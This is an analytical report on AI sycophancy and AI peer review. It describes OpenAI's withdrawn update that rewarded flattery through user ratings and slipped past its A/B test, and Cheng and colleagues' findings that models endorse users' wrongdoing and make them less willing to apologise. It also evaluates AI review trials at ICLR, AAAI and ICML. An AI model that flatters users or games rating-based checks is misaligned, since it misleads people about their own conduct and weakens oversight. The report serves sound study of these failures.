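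A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, while the thumbs data scores flattery 1.5 points above the correction. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the correction scores 0.5 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5). With equal weights, flattery scores 0.25 points higher, and training starts to favour it even though the main signal hasn't changed.

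Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and people seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

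The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this failure because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the update had trained the model on. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and then do well in a test that counts their ratings.

The expert testers did better, but one success doesn't show how reliable they are. OpenAI hasn't said how often testers felt the same unease about updates that turned out well. If they feel it about most updates, a company that acted on it every time would block most of its releases.

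### How much of the explanation outsiders can check

Users saw the flattery, and OpenAI publicly withdrew the update, but the explanation of the causes comes only from OpenAI. Outsiders can't confirm that the thumbs signal made the model more sycophantic, that the main signal had been limiting sycophancy, or that the changes were harmful only in combination. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes measurements. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

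OpenAI could test the explanation by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. Without such a test, the best support comes from research outside OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues had found that people's comparisons favour answers that agree with the user, and Shapira and colleagues proved that optimisation can amplify such a preference. These results make the thumbs signal a plausible cause, but they can't show how much it contributed compared with the other changes in the same update.

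Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The last of these resembles the hindsight ratings in the simulated shop, but personal advice is harder to judge in hindsight than a purchase. A woman whom a chatbot encouraged to cut off contact with her sister may never learn what a better adviser would have said, and she could stay satisfied with the advice for years.

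### How often models side with the user

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone who asks whether she treated a friend unfairly wants the model to evaluate her conduct and her reasons for it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models endorse such users' actions and how the endorsement affects the users.

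Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three collections of text. The first held 3,027 requests for advice, each with a human reply from an advice columnist or a popular Reddit comment. The second held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. All of these posts had received a verdict against the person who wrote them. The third held 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

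One forum poster found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A human replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the poster was not at fault and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

The paper reports that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a difference in percentage points, not a percentage increase:

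| Texts | People endorsed the user | Models endorsed the user (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% | 48 points |
| Forum posts with a verdict against the writer | 0% | 51% | 51 points |
| Statements about harmful acts | no human replies | 47% | none available |

The paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists each model's counts on the requests for advice, and the 87% is the average of the resulting rates. Going from 39% to 87% means endorsing users about 123% more often. The paper doesn't explain where the 49 comes from, but it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. If that is the origin, the calculation assumes that people would never have endorsed any of the acts in the third collection.

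The rates also leave out most of the replies. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o label each reply to the first and third collections, and counted only those that explicitly endorsed the user's action or explicitly declined to. Models endorsed the act in about 10% of all replies to the statements about harmful acts, declined to endorse it in 12%, and did neither in 77%. GPT-5's published rate is 57%, but it explicitly endorsed the act in only about 4% of all its replies to these statements.

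Leaving out the other replies was reasonable because two human annotators couldn't reliably separate tacit endorsement from neutrality, though they agreed 84% of the time on whether a reply endorsed the action or declined to. A reply that helps someone carry out a spiteful plan without commenting on it may encourage that person as much as praise does. Still, leaving these replies out affects the size of the gap between models and people. When all replies to the requests for advice are counted, people explicitly endorsed the user 12% of the time, GPT-4o 19% and GPT-5 39%, while two of the smaller models did so about as often as people.

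The forum result is hard to interpret because models had to choose between two verdicts, and the forum had sided against the writer in every post. A model choosing at random would side with the writer 50% of the time, almost exactly the average that Cheng and colleagues found. To separate flattery from poor judgement, we would also need the models' verdicts on posts where the forum had sided with the writer. A sycophantic model would get nearly all of those right, while a model choosing at random would get only half. The advice requests give better evidence, because models endorsed users in 87% of the replies that took a clear position, which chance can't explain.

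Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, and the newest was GPT-5. Sycophancy can change a lot from one version to the next, as it did between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. The figures show that in 2025 widely used models sided with users more than people did, but they are a poor guide to the leading models at the end of 2026.

### What endorsement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the forum had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. These conflicts were similar to everyday examples such as not inviting a sibling to a party. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat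 the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on a seven-point scale after support than after criticism:

| | Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

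Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

People nevertheless preferred the supportive assistant. After discussing their own conflicts, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. OpenAI described the same pattern in its A/B test. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

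The experiments compared supportive advisers with critical ones, but compared neither with a neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people often took neutral replies as support. Without a neutral comparison, the differences could come from support making people more stubborn, criticism making them more contrite, or both. If a neutral conversation would have left people halfway between the two groups, support accounts for only half of each difference.

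The same limitation applies to people's preferences. The critical assistant had instructions to find the user's behaviour unacceptable whatever she told it. Many people would dislike an adviser like that, so the result doesn't show that users would prefer flattery to an assistant that listened and sometimes agreed with them.

It is also unclear how many of the people discussing their own conflicts had anything to apologise for, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous situations and nobody heard the other side. The experiment can show that an assistant changed people's minds, but not that it changed them for the worse. The researchers also did not check whether participants actually apologised later.

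Participants had little sign that the assistant's stance was set before they typed anything. In their written comments, 7% of those who talked to the supportive version and 8% of those who talked to the critical one described it as objective or unbiased. From one conversation, a person can't easily tell whether a model evaluated her reasoning or would have approved of anything.

Two simple remedies did not help. Making the replies less warm and human-like did not significantly change how far they shifted people's judgement of the dispute. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less and rate it lower, but the reply influenced them just as much. A warning label may therefore change what people say about a model without protecting them from its influence.

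In the conversations, the supportive assistant raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical one. Developers could also have a model describe how the dispute might look to the other person before it gives a verdict. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this separately, so it may matter much less than the verdict itself.

### A randomised trial on peer reviewers

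Reviewers for scientific conferences describe a paper's strengths and weaknesses and score it. Their reviews are human reasoning on difficult questions, and authors often complain that the reviews are vague or mistaken. The machine learning conference ICLR let researchers test whether a model could improve them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly divided the papers submitted for 2025 into three equal groups. Their system would comment on all reviews of papers in the first group, half of the reviews in the second, and none in the third.

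An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It made several calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two calls produced comments independently, and later calls merged the comments, removed inaccurate or petty ones, and formatted the rest. The result had to pass automatic tests before the reviewer saw it. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could read the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

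Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments and 9.4% of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the first group leaves out 2,692 reviews that the system skipped as already good enough and 829 whose draft comments failed the automatic tests. Even if nobody revised any of those 3,521 reviews, the revision rate for all reviews selected for feedback would be 22.4%, which is 13 points above the control group. Reviews were selected at random, so the feedback must have caused most of that difference.

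It is less certain whether the revised reviews were better. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews whose writers adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't cover reviewers who adopted fewer. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and the paper cites earlier evidence that people overrate long reviews. The researchers judged how clear and specific the reviews were, not whether the criticisms were correct.

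Reviewers used the comments in different ways. One had asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead, which is a better question. Another had complained that a paper tested its method only on classifying images. The system suggested two questions about extending the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. Both revisions count as successes in the trial, but the second reviewer may have contributed no new thought.

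The feedback had small effects on the discussion that followed. Authors' replies were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to them were 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The trial is the strongest causal evidence from real use discussed here, but it hardly tested whether a model can find errors in expert reasoning. The system seldom commented on reviewers' misunderstandings, because such comments required certainty and a quotation from the paper that proved the mistake. It mostly asked reviewers to be more specific, which they can do without correcting a mistaken criticism. The team that built the system also evaluated it, and one member signed *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the team's report on the conference's blog, as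 an associate program chair.

### An AI review for every paper

The organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, had a model review the papers themselves. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which wrote a clearly labelled review of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for under $1 per paper. The system used GPT-5 in separate stages to examine a paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. The AI reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

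Biswas and colleagues asked authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine qualities. They led by the most on identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They did worse than human reviews on overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

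Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. This difference alone could affect the overall comparison. If authors rated reviews 0 on average and everyone else rated them 0.5, regardless of who wrote them, AI reviews would come out about 0.18 points ahead without being any better. The measured leads on technical errors and new points are much larger than that, and Biswas and colleagues found smaller differences among reviewers and committee members than among authors. The size of the overall lead is still doubtful.

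Respondents were also volunteers, and they knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors may have resented human reviews for their low scores, whereas the AI reviews had no scores.

Respondents left 320 usable written comments. The most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. People also objected that the reviews dwelt on minor faults, were too long, misread parts of papers and showed a shallow grasp of particular fields. One author, who was mostly impressed, wrote that the review leaned towards "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". Some respondents worried that AI reviews would mislead the people making decisions, that authors would start writing to get good reviews from the model, or that researchers would lose the skill of reviewing. Many objected on principle, because they thought using AI undermines the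 trust and human effort that peer review depends on.

Among reviewers and committee members, 47% said the AI review had found something that a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% said it had missed something that a person would probably have caught. This suggests that AI and human reviewers catch different things, but only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Every paper received an AI review, so there is no comparison group to show whether the reviews changed or improved any decisions.

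To test the system against known errors, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in published papers. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to the same model. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%), which fits the respondents' main complaint. The specialised stage had found 53% of the significance errors, so the system left some errors it had detected out of the final review.

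Some of the errors counted in these rates weren't worth finding. Two people examined 35 of them, and both considered only 22 serious enough for a reviewer to mention. The test also doesn't show how often the system reports faults in sound work, and no human reviewers took it. It therefore supports the claim that several stages work better than one, but not that the system finds more errors than people do.

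### AI reviews and the final decision

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined AI reviews that did not come from an official system. Detection software classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Reviewers had presumably asked a model to write them.

Baumann and colleagues tested how well average review scores predicted whether the conference accepted a paper, using 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review. When one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted paper has the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, so the AI scores predicted the decision better than chance but less well than the human scores.

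The gap may exaggerate the difference in judgement. Most reviews at the conference were human, so the human average for a typical paper probably combined more reviews, and averaging removes some of the noise. The people who made the decisions also saw the scores. If they trusted reviews that sounded human and discounted the others, the human scores would predict the decisions better even if the human reviewers' judgement was no better. The decisions are also an imperfect measure of a paper's quality. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at another conference in which two independent committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers.

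Baumann and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 and a Claude model review 60 of the papers. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The models also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 and 6.1 compared with 4.3 for human reviewers, which is consistent with the leniency towards weak research plans that Ho and colleagues measured in SoundnessBench. AI scores rose further when another model rewrote a paper without changing the science.

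AI reviews of the same paper also resembled one another more than human reviews did, averaging 0.88 on a measure of similarity in wording and content, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. An editor is therefore likely to learn less from a second AI review than from a second human one.

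These results are consistent with the AAAI survey. Respondents valued AI reviews for catching technical errors but criticised them for misjudging importance, and a paper's score depends heavily on importance. The systems also differed. AAAI's checked its work in stages, whereas a hurried reviewer may have pasted a paper into a chatbot. A model that finds faults well but judges their importance poorly is safer for authors to use, because they can check each point before they submit. ICML, another machine learning conference, offered authors such feedback in 2026 and reports that it helped them fix gaps in their theory and run new experiments.

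ICML also tried to keep models out of some of its reviews. Authors could either let their reviewers use a model to help them understand papers and polish their writing, or forbid models entirely. According to Baumann and colleagues, the organisers marked the papers so that they could tell when a reviewer had given a paper to a model. They flagged about 1% of all reviews, each by someone who had agreed not to use a model, and rejected 497 submissions as a result. Developers who pay people for ratings face the same problem, because a rater can paste in a model's verdict and the developer will record it as human feedback.
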